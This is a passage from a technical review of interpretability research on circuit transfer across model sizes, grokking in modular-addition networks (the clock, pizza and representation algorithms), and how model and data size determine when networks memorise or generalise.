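Direct attribution is also a weak standard here because it ranks whole components instead of the edges between them. Mueller and colleagues measured how far circuits of different sizes depart from full faithfulness. For name completion in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average departure was 0.19 with a gradient method that ranks components and 0.01 with a similar method that ranks edges.

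"Zero-shot" also makes the test sound harder than it was for most tasks. When Shao and colleagues tested addition, the training tasks included subtraction, and when they tested one set of science questions, the training tasks included the other. The colour questions had the same multiple-choice format as the science questions. Only name completion had no similar task in training, and its score was 0.31.

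The small model's scores did help in this case. Shuffling those scores before applying W lowered the results on every task, to between 0.25 and 0.40. A more flexible, nonlinear map did better on its training tasks and closely related ones, but its zero-shot average was only 0.32.

### Weaker transfer to larger models and in Qwen2.5

The same method was much less competitive for other pairs of models. These are averages across tasks:

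| Transfer | Direct attribution | Zero-shot transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer gets harder as the gap in size grows. In Llama 3, though, circuits predicted from the 1-billion-parameter model scored about the same in the 8-billion model as in the 3-billion one, while the score for direct attribution nearly doubled. Predictions for the 8-billion model were also worse from the 3-billion model than from the 1-billion one, even though the size gap was smaller. Shao and colleagues suggest that small models can provide a cleaner signal because attribution becomes less reliable as models grow, but this doesn't fit the higher direct-attribution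 scores in the 8-billion model.

The Qwen2.5 results are close to random. The paper reports transfer as a percentage of the direct-attribution score, which makes these results look better than they are. On the colour questions, for example, the best predicted circuit for Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.30, compared with 1.07 for direct attribution. That is a recovery of 28%, but a random map would recover 23%. The learned map closed only about 6% of the gap between the random baseline and direct attribution.

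Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both use grouped-query attention, so this feature alone doesn't make a larger model's circuit easy to predict. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 may organise its components differently or have noisier importance scores.

### Knowing where to look and knowing what a component does

The components in a faithful predicted circuit may do different jobs from those in the small model's circuit, and may not have been identified from the small model's scores. For one transfer from 1 to 8 billion parameters in Llama 3, shuffling the small model's scores raised the name-completion score to 0.56, compared with 0.43 for the best unshuffled result. On the colour questions, one transfer from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.60 with shuffled scores and at most 0.36 without shuffling. In these cases, W must have picked out useful components in the larger model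 without relying on which components mattered in the small one.

The method can also fail where a circuit does transfer. When Shao and colleagues used GPT-2 small to predict the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Medium, zero-shot transfer scored 0.25, the same as a random map, while direct attribution scored 1.42. Yet Merullo and colleagues had already shown that the circuit known from GPT-2 small reappears in GPT-2 Medium, with the same main kinds of heads connected in much the same way. They did this by testing what each kind of head did, and a ranking of components can't replace such tests.

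## The modular-addition circuit in small networks that grok

When a small network performs only one task, researchers can write its algorithm as a formula, as well as rank its components and identify what each one does. They can then check whether other networks use the same formula. The best-studied case is modular addition.

### The discovery of grokking

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 11 + 3 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. In general, (a + b) mod P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P.

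In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table of answers for modular addition or a similar operation, then tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

Power and colleagues' main example was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. The network learned the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000, and it needed close to 1 million steps to get nearly all of it right. They called this late generalisation grokking. It was surprising because a network that has already memorised its training examples seems to have little left to learn from them.

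The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five items. When they trained on 25–30% of the table, each percentage point of data they removed raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other training methods they tried.

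### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 computes its answers. The model has four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons, and its input is a, b and an equals sign.

The network first places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, so adding 1 to the number moves it k/113 of a full turn. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle. This network relied on five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

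The attention heads and MLP block then add the two angles. Writing θ for the angle of a and φ for the angle of b, they use the standard identities

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ.

Finally, the output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer c and add up the results:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where α_k is the weight on frequency k. A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. All five cosines reach 1 together only when c is the right answer.

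Take 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 50 is at 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn. Six full turns use up 678 steps and leave 22, which is an angle of 70.1°. In the same way, 80 ends up at 328.1°. The identities give

cos = 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.79

sin = 0.940 × 0.849 + 0.341 × (−0.528) = 0.62.

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle of 17 on this circle. The next table gives the cosine terms for four possible answers, with all five frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

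| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

With frequency 14 alone, 25 would score almost as high as the correct answer, 17, because adding 8 to a number moves it 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it started. The other frequencies give close scores to different pairs of numbers, so they rule out 25. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 33 and 1, reach only about half the score of 17.

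### Replacing the network with the formula

Nanda and colleagues tested the formula more strictly than researchers usually test a circuit in a language model. In the name-completion studies, researchers left the circuit's components running normally and changed only the rest of the model. Nanda and colleagues could replace parts of the network with the values their equations predicted.

Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed an equation with a single frequency. Replacing the outputs of all 433 with values from those equations raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. The whole formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

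### Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much it relied on them. They defined two progress measures:

- *Restricted loss* keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
- *Excluded loss* removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else, using only the training examples. It is low while the network can still get by on memorisation.

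The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and one epoch was one pass through them. Training went through three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

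During circuit formation, the training and test losses barely move, but excluded loss rises, which means the network is coming to depend on the five frequencies even for examples it had already memorised. Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup, when the general algorithm is largely in place and the memorising components fade. Until then, those components still contribute to the logits for unseen pairs without helping to predict the answer.

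Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which favours the general algorithm because it fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. However, Power and colleagues' division example grokked without weight decay, so it can't be essential in every set-up. One proposal is that instabilities in the optimiser can have a similar effect.

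Progress measures of this kind are hard to use as warnings. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other small transformers use the addition algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. They named that algorithm the clock and reported a second one, the pizza, in networks trained on addition modulo 59.

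The clock and pizza algorithms both start by placing the input numbers, a and b, as points on circles. The clock algorithm then adds their angles, which requires multiplying information about a by information about b. Attention can do this because it multiplies one token's values by a weight that can depend on another token. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which needs only addition.

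A 12-hour clock face shows why midpoints are useful. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 o'clock. The first pair's midpoint lies towards 2, at 0.87 of the distance from the centre to the rim. The second pair's midpoint lies in the same direction, at 0.5 of that distance. The third pair's midpoint lies towards 8, on the opposite side. All three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, and every sum has its own line. To find the answer, the network has to identify the line, regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary MLP neurons.

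The weakness is that 5 and 11 also add up to 4 o'clock, but they are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The two formulas for the logits differ accordingly:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the second formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the right answer's logit depended on the difference between a and b. It did in a network with constant attention, where the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. It mostly did not in a standard transformer. The pizza network also relied more on having several circles. It was right 91.4% of the time with only its three main circles, while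 the standard network was right every time with three.

The next experiment is the one that bears most directly on scale. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with vectors of 32 to 512 numbers, and blended each network's learned attention M with constant attention J:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

Networks with a high α learned the clock algorithm and those with a low α learned the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to a higher α as the networks got wider. At an intermediate α, a narrow network could therefore learn the clock while a wider one, trained on the same task to the same perfect accuracy, learned the pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width adds more capacity to the linear layers than to attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

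Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had number embeddings that formed clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves instead. These results seem to conflict with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. This may be partly because Zhong and colleagues set a very strict threshold, which an embedding can fail even if it contains some circular structure.

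### The same family of solutions in other groups

Modular addition belongs to a larger class of tasks in which a network combines two elements of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five items form another, where combining means doing one rearrangement after the other. Unlike in addition, the order of the two rearrangements can change the result.

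Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a in such a way that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two elements. The network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each possible answer c by

logit(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the three matrices cancel out, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the formula becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so each of Nanda and colleagues' frequencies corresponds to one representation.

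Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler MLP networks on seven groups, with four runs of each, and reported that all of them used this algorithm. The three stages of grokking also appeared in a network that learned to combine rearrangements of five items.

The details varied a lot, however. In 50 runs on those rearrangements, networks with the same design and training data learned different representations, in different numbers and sometimes in a different order. Networks learned simpler representations more often, but the researchers could not predict from simplicity alone which ones a network would learn. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLP networks, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that a researcher can describe the family of possible circuits but can't tell from one network which of them another will use.

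*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a reason for some of this variation. In two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one that comes to dominate depends on the neuron's random starting weights, so two runs with different starting weights usually end up with different frequencies.

Dashiell Stander and others soon disputed even the claim that the networks share a family of algorithms. They reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, which sorts the elements into subsets called cosets.

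### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are all versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. These two sets are examples of cosets, and only 10 is in both.

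This exact method can't work for a prime number such as 113, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use *approximate* cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. In the worked example, 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 are neighbours on the circle with frequency 14, so neurons with that frequency respond to them similarly. Each of the other frequencies has its own set of neighbours around 17. Each set leaves several candidates, but only 17 is at the centre of every set.

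A strategy this general could risk fitting any network that gets the right answers, but it does make a testable prediction. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network picks m frequencies at random, then the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. For a modulus a hundred times as large, eight are enough. The number of frequencies should therefore grow only with the logarithm of n, and this is what the researchers found in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs.

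McCracken and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. This approximation improved as networks got wider, which is encouraging for transfer across scale. It did not hold throughout the deeper transformers, where many neurons in later layers also tracked a + b directly. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding used every available frequency. Adding a second layer or a learned embedding reduced this to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

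In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the distinction between clock and pizza. They downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and plotted the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. If the clock network had already added the angles, its points should have formed a circle. Both networks produced a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. In both, the neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to distinguish pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

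This is strong evidence that the two networks combine their inputs in the same way at first. Their outputs still differed, because only one network's logits depended heavily on the difference between a and b. Not all designs produce a disc. An MLP that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, arranged them on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

### How the level of description changes the verdict

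Much of the disagreement about whether small networks learn the same circuit comes from comparing them at different levels of detail.

| What researchers compare | Do the networks match? |
|---|---|
| Which frequencies or representations they use | No, these vary between runs |
| How many they use | Not exactly, and it depends on the design |
| How they combine the two inputs | Disputed for transformers; different in some MLPs |
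| The form of first-layer neurons | Yes, in nearly all the modular-addition networks tested |
| The overall strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |

The more abstract levels still help a researcher studying a new network, who can look for waves in the neurons and expect a small number of frequencies. But they don't identify the frequencies, so a researcher who wanted to disable addition in that network would have to find them from scratch. Removing frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which mattered in Nanda and colleagues' network, would probably do very little.

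The evidence that the most abstract level is universal also covers only two kinds of group. McCracken and colleagues ran their own experiments on modular addition and relied on Stander's results for rearrangements. They chose these as the two extremes of group structure and left the groups in between for future work.

### What Nanda thinks the work established

The algorithm first appeared in a forum post by Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. In a later review of the post, Nanda said he was proud of it, mainly because it proved that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He considered the algorithm itself and the explanation of grokking much less important, and thought other people overrated both.

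One of his reasons was that the techniques were specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models, although he hoped the algorithm might be relevant to how language models add. Another was that grokking is fragile. It requires many passes over the same examples, and a network generalises straight away if given slightly more data or only memorises if given slightly less. He saw some hints in this work that language models learn individual circuits in sudden jumps, but thought the idea needed much more evidence from real models.

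Nanda also warned that people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret real models, including one-layer language models. He considers even small language models decent stand-ins for the systems he ultimately wants to understand. He doesn't think the same of networks trained on algorithmic tasks, unless the task captures an important property of real models.

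## How model size determines whether grokking occurs

Grokking depends on the size of the network as well as the amount of training data. In experiments with modular arithmetic, larger transformers memorised their training examples first and generalised later, while smaller ones trained on the same examples could generalise without delay. Researchers explain this as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that works for every input. They disagree about whether the outcome depends mainly on how efficiently each circuit uses the weights, how much the network can store, or how fast it learns each circuit.

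### Why a network abandons what it memorised

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, develop Nanda and colleagues' idea that weight decay favours the general algorithm because it needs smaller weights. The memorising circuit and the generalising one (in modular addition, the trigonometric algorithm) can both answer the training examples perfectly, but they differ in efficiency, which is how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Training minimises

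loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²,

where the second term is weight decay and α is its strength. Larger logits make the right answers more confident, which lowers the first term, but they need larger weights, which raise the second.

Suppose the memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 to produce the same logit that the generalising circuit produces with a norm of 10. The penalty is then 200α for the memorising circuit and 50α for the generalising one. The network can therefore lower its loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, without changing its answers to the training examples.

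This explains why the network ends up generalising, but the delay also requires the generalising circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct on every example and one correct only on the training set. When the correct table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation showed grokking. When the correct table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

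### What happens with too little data

The theory also predicts an effect of dataset size. The memorising circuit must store each new training example, so it should need a larger norm to produce the same logits as the dataset grows. The generalising circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. The two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and below that size weight decay should favour memorisation.

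Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels so that those networks could only memorise. These networks did need a larger norm as the dataset grew, while networks that relied on the trigonometric algorithm did not. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds.

A more surprising prediction was that a network could lose its ability to generalise, an effect called ungrokking. To test this, networks were first trained on all 12,769 pairs and then on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the networks had already learned the general algorithm. Changing the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to this threshold. The theory predicts this because weight decay penalises both circuits by the same rule.

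In theory, a network near the critical dataset size could also settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly, though it need not. At least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples clearly did this, including one that reached a test accuracy of 83%.

Varma and colleagues concluded that the idea of a single critical dataset size is oversimplified, because a network's starting weights and the course of its training affect which circuits it finds. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had first learned from the full dataset reached the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples.

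The bigger problem for the theory is that networks can grok without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' division example. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports modular-arithmetic networks that grokked without it while their parameter norm kept rising. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their account was incomplete and suggested that some other effect of training also favours efficient circuits.

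Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the role of the norm directly by holding it at a chosen value throughout training. Their networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, so the norm does not have to fall. But a higher norm delayed generalisation. In simple MLP networks the time grew as

time ∝ exp(7.5ρ),

where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at the moment of grokking. Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubled the time. This supports the view that pressure on the norm speeds up grokking, at least in these networks, but not that grokking requires it. The relationship changed when they added layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers use.

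### A map of model size and data size

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the theory to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that the critical dataset size, the number of examples needed to grok, fell as networks grew. Networks with vectors of 64 numbers generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while those with vectors of 32 needed 4,000. Larger networks can also memorise more random labels.

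Together, these two trends divide the possible combinations of model size and data size into four zones:

| Amount of training data | Outcome | Name |
|---|---|---|
| More than the network can memorise | It memorises some examples, then training and test accuracy rise together | Progression |
| Small enough to memorise, and below the critical size | It memorises and does not generalise | Ungrokking |
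| Small enough to memorise, and near the critical size | It memorises, then partly generalises | Semi-grokking |
| Small enough to memorise, and above the critical size | It memorises, then generalises | Grokking |

Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" more broadly than Varma and colleagues do, since their networks in this zone never generalised in the first place.

The map accounts for a pattern called double descent, in which larger models do better, then worse, then better again. With 2,600 training examples, some of the smallest networks partly generalised, those with vectors of 24 to 40 numbers did not generalise at all, and test accuracy partly recovered in larger ones. The smallest networks could not memorise everything, so they could reduce their training loss further only by learning a general rule. The middle ones could memorise everything, and they had too little data for generalising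 to be more efficient than memorising. With 4,000 examples or more, test accuracy rose steadily with size.

Huang and colleagues tested the map on a harder task, (a + b)² modulo 113, which should raise the critical dataset size and deepen the dip, and it did both. With 3,000 examples, networks with vectors of 24 numbers failed completely, which had not happened with ordinary addition. Someone comparing one small and one large network could therefore find that size helps or that it hurts, depending on how much data both were trained on.

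Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with at least as many randomly labelled subtraction examples, which the networks had to memorise. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times as large to generalise on addition as they did with addition alone. The researchers suggest that abilities might appear suddenly in large language models for a similar reason, since those models must store many facts while learning general skills. This is an analogy, but the experiment shows that the size a network needs to learn a task alone can be a poor guide to the size it needs when it has other things to learn.

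### How much a network can store

Huang and colleagues' map depends on how much a network can memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that the time it takes to memorise also matters. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime p, using half of the p(p − 1) possible pairs. Their main experiments covered the ten primes from 97 to 139. They varied the number of parameters by changing the length of the vectors, and trained each model with ten random seeds.

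They first estimated information capacity, the number of bits of arbitrary data a network can store, with a method adapted from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* This differs from feature capacity, which concerns how a network divides its dimensions among features. The method trains a network on random labels, which it can only memorise, and adds up

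bits stored = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ p(y)),

where V is the number of possible labels and p(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct one. A network that guesses uniformly gives each label a probability of 1/V and stores nothing. A perfect one stores log₂ V bits per example. As the dataset grows, the total rises until the network is full.

Song and Ye's networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, compared with about 3.6 in the GPT-style models of Morris and colleagues. The gap may be partly because Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. A capacity measured in one training set-up may not hold in another.

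For p = 113, half the pairs is 6,328 examples. There are 115 possible labels, because the vocabulary also includes the division and equals signs, so the training set contains

6,328 × log₂ 115 ≈ 43,300 bits.

A network with about 55,000 parameters has enough capacity to store the training data, but Song and Ye found that networks well above that size still generalised without delay. Capacity alone therefore doesn't determine the size at which networks start to memorise first and generalise later.

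### How long a network takes to memorise

The reason is that a network with enough room may still take a very long time to memorise. Song and Ye measured how many epochs each network needed to reach 99% accuracy on random labels containing as much information as the division task. Across all sizes and primes, the results fell close to a single curve:

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 f) epochs,

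where f is the number of bits in the data divided by the network's capacity. For p = 113, a network with 250,000 parameters has a capacity of about 196,000 bits. This makes f about 0.22 and the memorisation time about 140 epochs. With 1 million parameters, f is about 0.055 and the time is about 22 epochs.

In additional runs at p = 113, the formula was accurate for larger networks but not for the smallest ones. Networks with 146,000 parameters took 814 epochs on average, and the formula gives about 800. Networks with 1.5 million parameters took 17, and the formula gives 18. But two networks with 114,000 parameters took more than 10,000 epochs each, about four times the predicted figure. The formula underestimates such cases partly because Song and Ye fitted it only to runs that finished within 5,000 epochs. With 99,000 parameters, neither of two runs had finished after 30,000 epochs, although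 these networks had nearly 1.8 times the capacity the data required.

Song and Ye suggest that memorisation slows down because examples share parameters, so learning one disturbs others. In a simplified model, each of n stored examples blocks c of the P directions in which the weights could change. The expected share of an update that survives all of them (measured by squared length) is

(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nc/P).

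If progress is proportional to this share, the time needed grows as exp(nc/P), which has the same form as the measured curve. Setting c to one less than the number of labels also gives exponents close to the measured ones. Song and Ye chose that value after seeing the data, so the close match makes this explanation plausible but does not test it.

### Why smaller models can generalise first

Song and Ye compared memorisation time with generalisation time, the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems. Both fall as networks grow, but memorisation time falls much faster over the range where grokking begins. For p = 113, increasing the parameters from 146,000 to 250,000 cuts the predicted memorisation time from 800 epochs to 140, but the predicted generalisation time only from about 180 to 100.

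This produces three regimes:

- *Underfitting.* The smallest networks learn neither the training examples nor the general rule within the training budget. For p = 113, the first to succeed have slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters, so the general solution takes up less room than a full list of answers.
- *Immediate generalisation.* Somewhat larger networks could store the answers, but they learn the general rule sooner. Learning the rule also gives them the right answers on the training set, so there is no delay.
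- *Grokking.* Still larger networks memorise so quickly that they fit the training set before they have finished learning the general rule.

A larger network can show a longer delay between fitting its training data and generalising, without taking longer to generalise, because its training accuracy rises earlier. A researcher who looked only for grokking might conclude that the smaller network had failed to learn the circuit, when it had learned it without first memorising the training data.

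### The prediction that large primes prevent consistent grokking

Memorisation time can't keep falling at this rate, because the exponential levels off as f approaches zero. Generalisation time, however, keeps falling in Song and Ye's fitted law. A larger prime also means more training data, so a network must be larger to memorise quickly, and at that size it may generalise even faster. Above some prime, then, no network should consistently memorise first.

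To estimate that prime, Song and Ye fitted both times over a narrower range, in which the data filled at least 22% of a network's capacity:

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^−0.452 × P^−1.11

memorisation time = 2.94 × exp(15.5 f).

These curves stop crossing at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval of 149 to 193. Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. They counted a size as grokking consistently only if all ten runs reached 99% training accuracy before 98% test accuracy. Three sizes met this standard at p = 173, one at p = 181 and one at p = 191, so 168 was not an exact cutoff. At p = 197 and p = 199, none of the 19 sizes they tried for each prime met it.

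The result depends heavily on requiring all ten runs to agree. At p = 197, eight of ten runs with 3.3 million parameters had a delay, though it lasted only one or two epochs. A separate analysis with five seeds counted this size as grokking consistently. So grokking became less reliable at large primes but did not disappear.

A stronger test was to use less data at p = 197, which should make memorisation easier and restore consistent grokking. With five seeds per size, consistent grokking returned at about 760,000 parameters when 40% of the pairs were used instead of half, and at about 210,000 when 30% were used.

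The figure of 168 is less reliable because it depends on the two laws at f ≈ 0.07, far outside the range used to fit them. Both laws also seem to underestimate the times for large networks. For p = 113, the second memorisation law gives 5 epochs at 1.5 million parameters, but the measured average was 17. The generalisation law gives about 40 epochs at 554,000 parameters, but one run took about 95. These errors partly cancel when the two times are compared, which may be why the prediction was roughly right.

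### How well the crossing point predicts grokking

Across the ten primes in the main experiments, the size at which the measured curves crossed predicted the order in which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. This size predicted the onset better than the prime alone or the size needed to store the data.

However, consistent grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing point, and about 60% smaller for modular addition and multiplication. Anyone predicting the onset for a new task would first have to measure this gap.

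At p = 113, all ten runs with 146,000 parameters already showed a delay, even though networks of that size took about 800 epochs to memorise random labels and should take only about 180 to generalise. One likely reason is that random labels are harder to fit than division, where partial progress on the general rule also helps fit the training examples. The shortest delay at this size was 3 epochs. Song and Ye count any delay as grokking, so the onset they report marks a much smaller effect than the one Power and colleagues discovered.

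Memorisation time and generalisation time are also hard to separate. A network probably keeps memorising while it learns to generalise, so the measured generalisation time may include some memorisation. Song and Ye also calculated both generalisation time and delay from the same record of test accuracy, so some correlation between the crossing and the onset is likely.

Their way of measuring accuracy may also make small networks seem to generalise with less delay than they do. They measured training accuracy with dropout on and test accuracy with it off. With random labels, turning dropout off made networks reach the training threshold 2 to 14 times sooner, and the difference was largest in the narrowest networks. If something similar happens with division, some small networks that seemed to generalise immediately had fitted the training set before they generalised.

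### Beyond small transformers

The effect of size on generalisation time seems to weaken once a network is well above the size it needs to grok. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained MLPs with 100,000 to 960,000 parameters on modular addition and division. Doubling the width cut the time to generalise by a factor of only 1.2, while doubling the share of pairs used for training cut it by a factor of about 4. By contrast, Song and Ye's generalisation law implies that doubling the width cuts the time by a factor of more than 4.

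The difference in architecture between the two studies may not be the whole explanation. Song and Ye fitted their law mostly to networks that were small for their data. In four single runs of their transformers at p = 113, with vectors of 64 to 512 numbers, generalisation time depended only weakly on width, much as in Kataria's networks.

The effect of depth is largely untested. Song and Ye tried networks with up to ten layers, but they could locate both the crossing and the onset in only 2 of 25 combinations of depth and prime. Their evidence is therefore about increasing width, while larger language models usually have more layers as well as more width.

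Language models also train on far more data than they can store. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, so it can't memorise its whole training set and then generalise, the way a small network does with a table of sums. Any grokking in such a model would have to involve a narrower skill or a set of examples small enough to memorise.

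## Addition and grokking in large language models

Nanda hoped that the modular-addition algorithm might help explain how language models add, and it partly does. Language models also represent numbers as points on circles, but researchers disagree about whether the models then follow one algorithm or combine many partial rules. Whether language models grok during pretraining is a separate question, since a model could learn these representations without a long delay between memorising and generalising.

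### Waves that find the last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary addition in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. Then they measured how much each attention layer and MLP block raised the logit of every possible answer, and used a Fourier transform to break the results down into waves.

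A wave with a period of 10 rises and falls once every ten numbers, so it can favour numbers that end in 5, such as 5, 15 and 25. A wave with a period of 2 can favour odd numbers over even ones. The strongest short waves in GPT-2 XL had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Nanda and colleagues' network did addition that wraps around at 113, so its waves had periods such as 113/14, or about 8.1.

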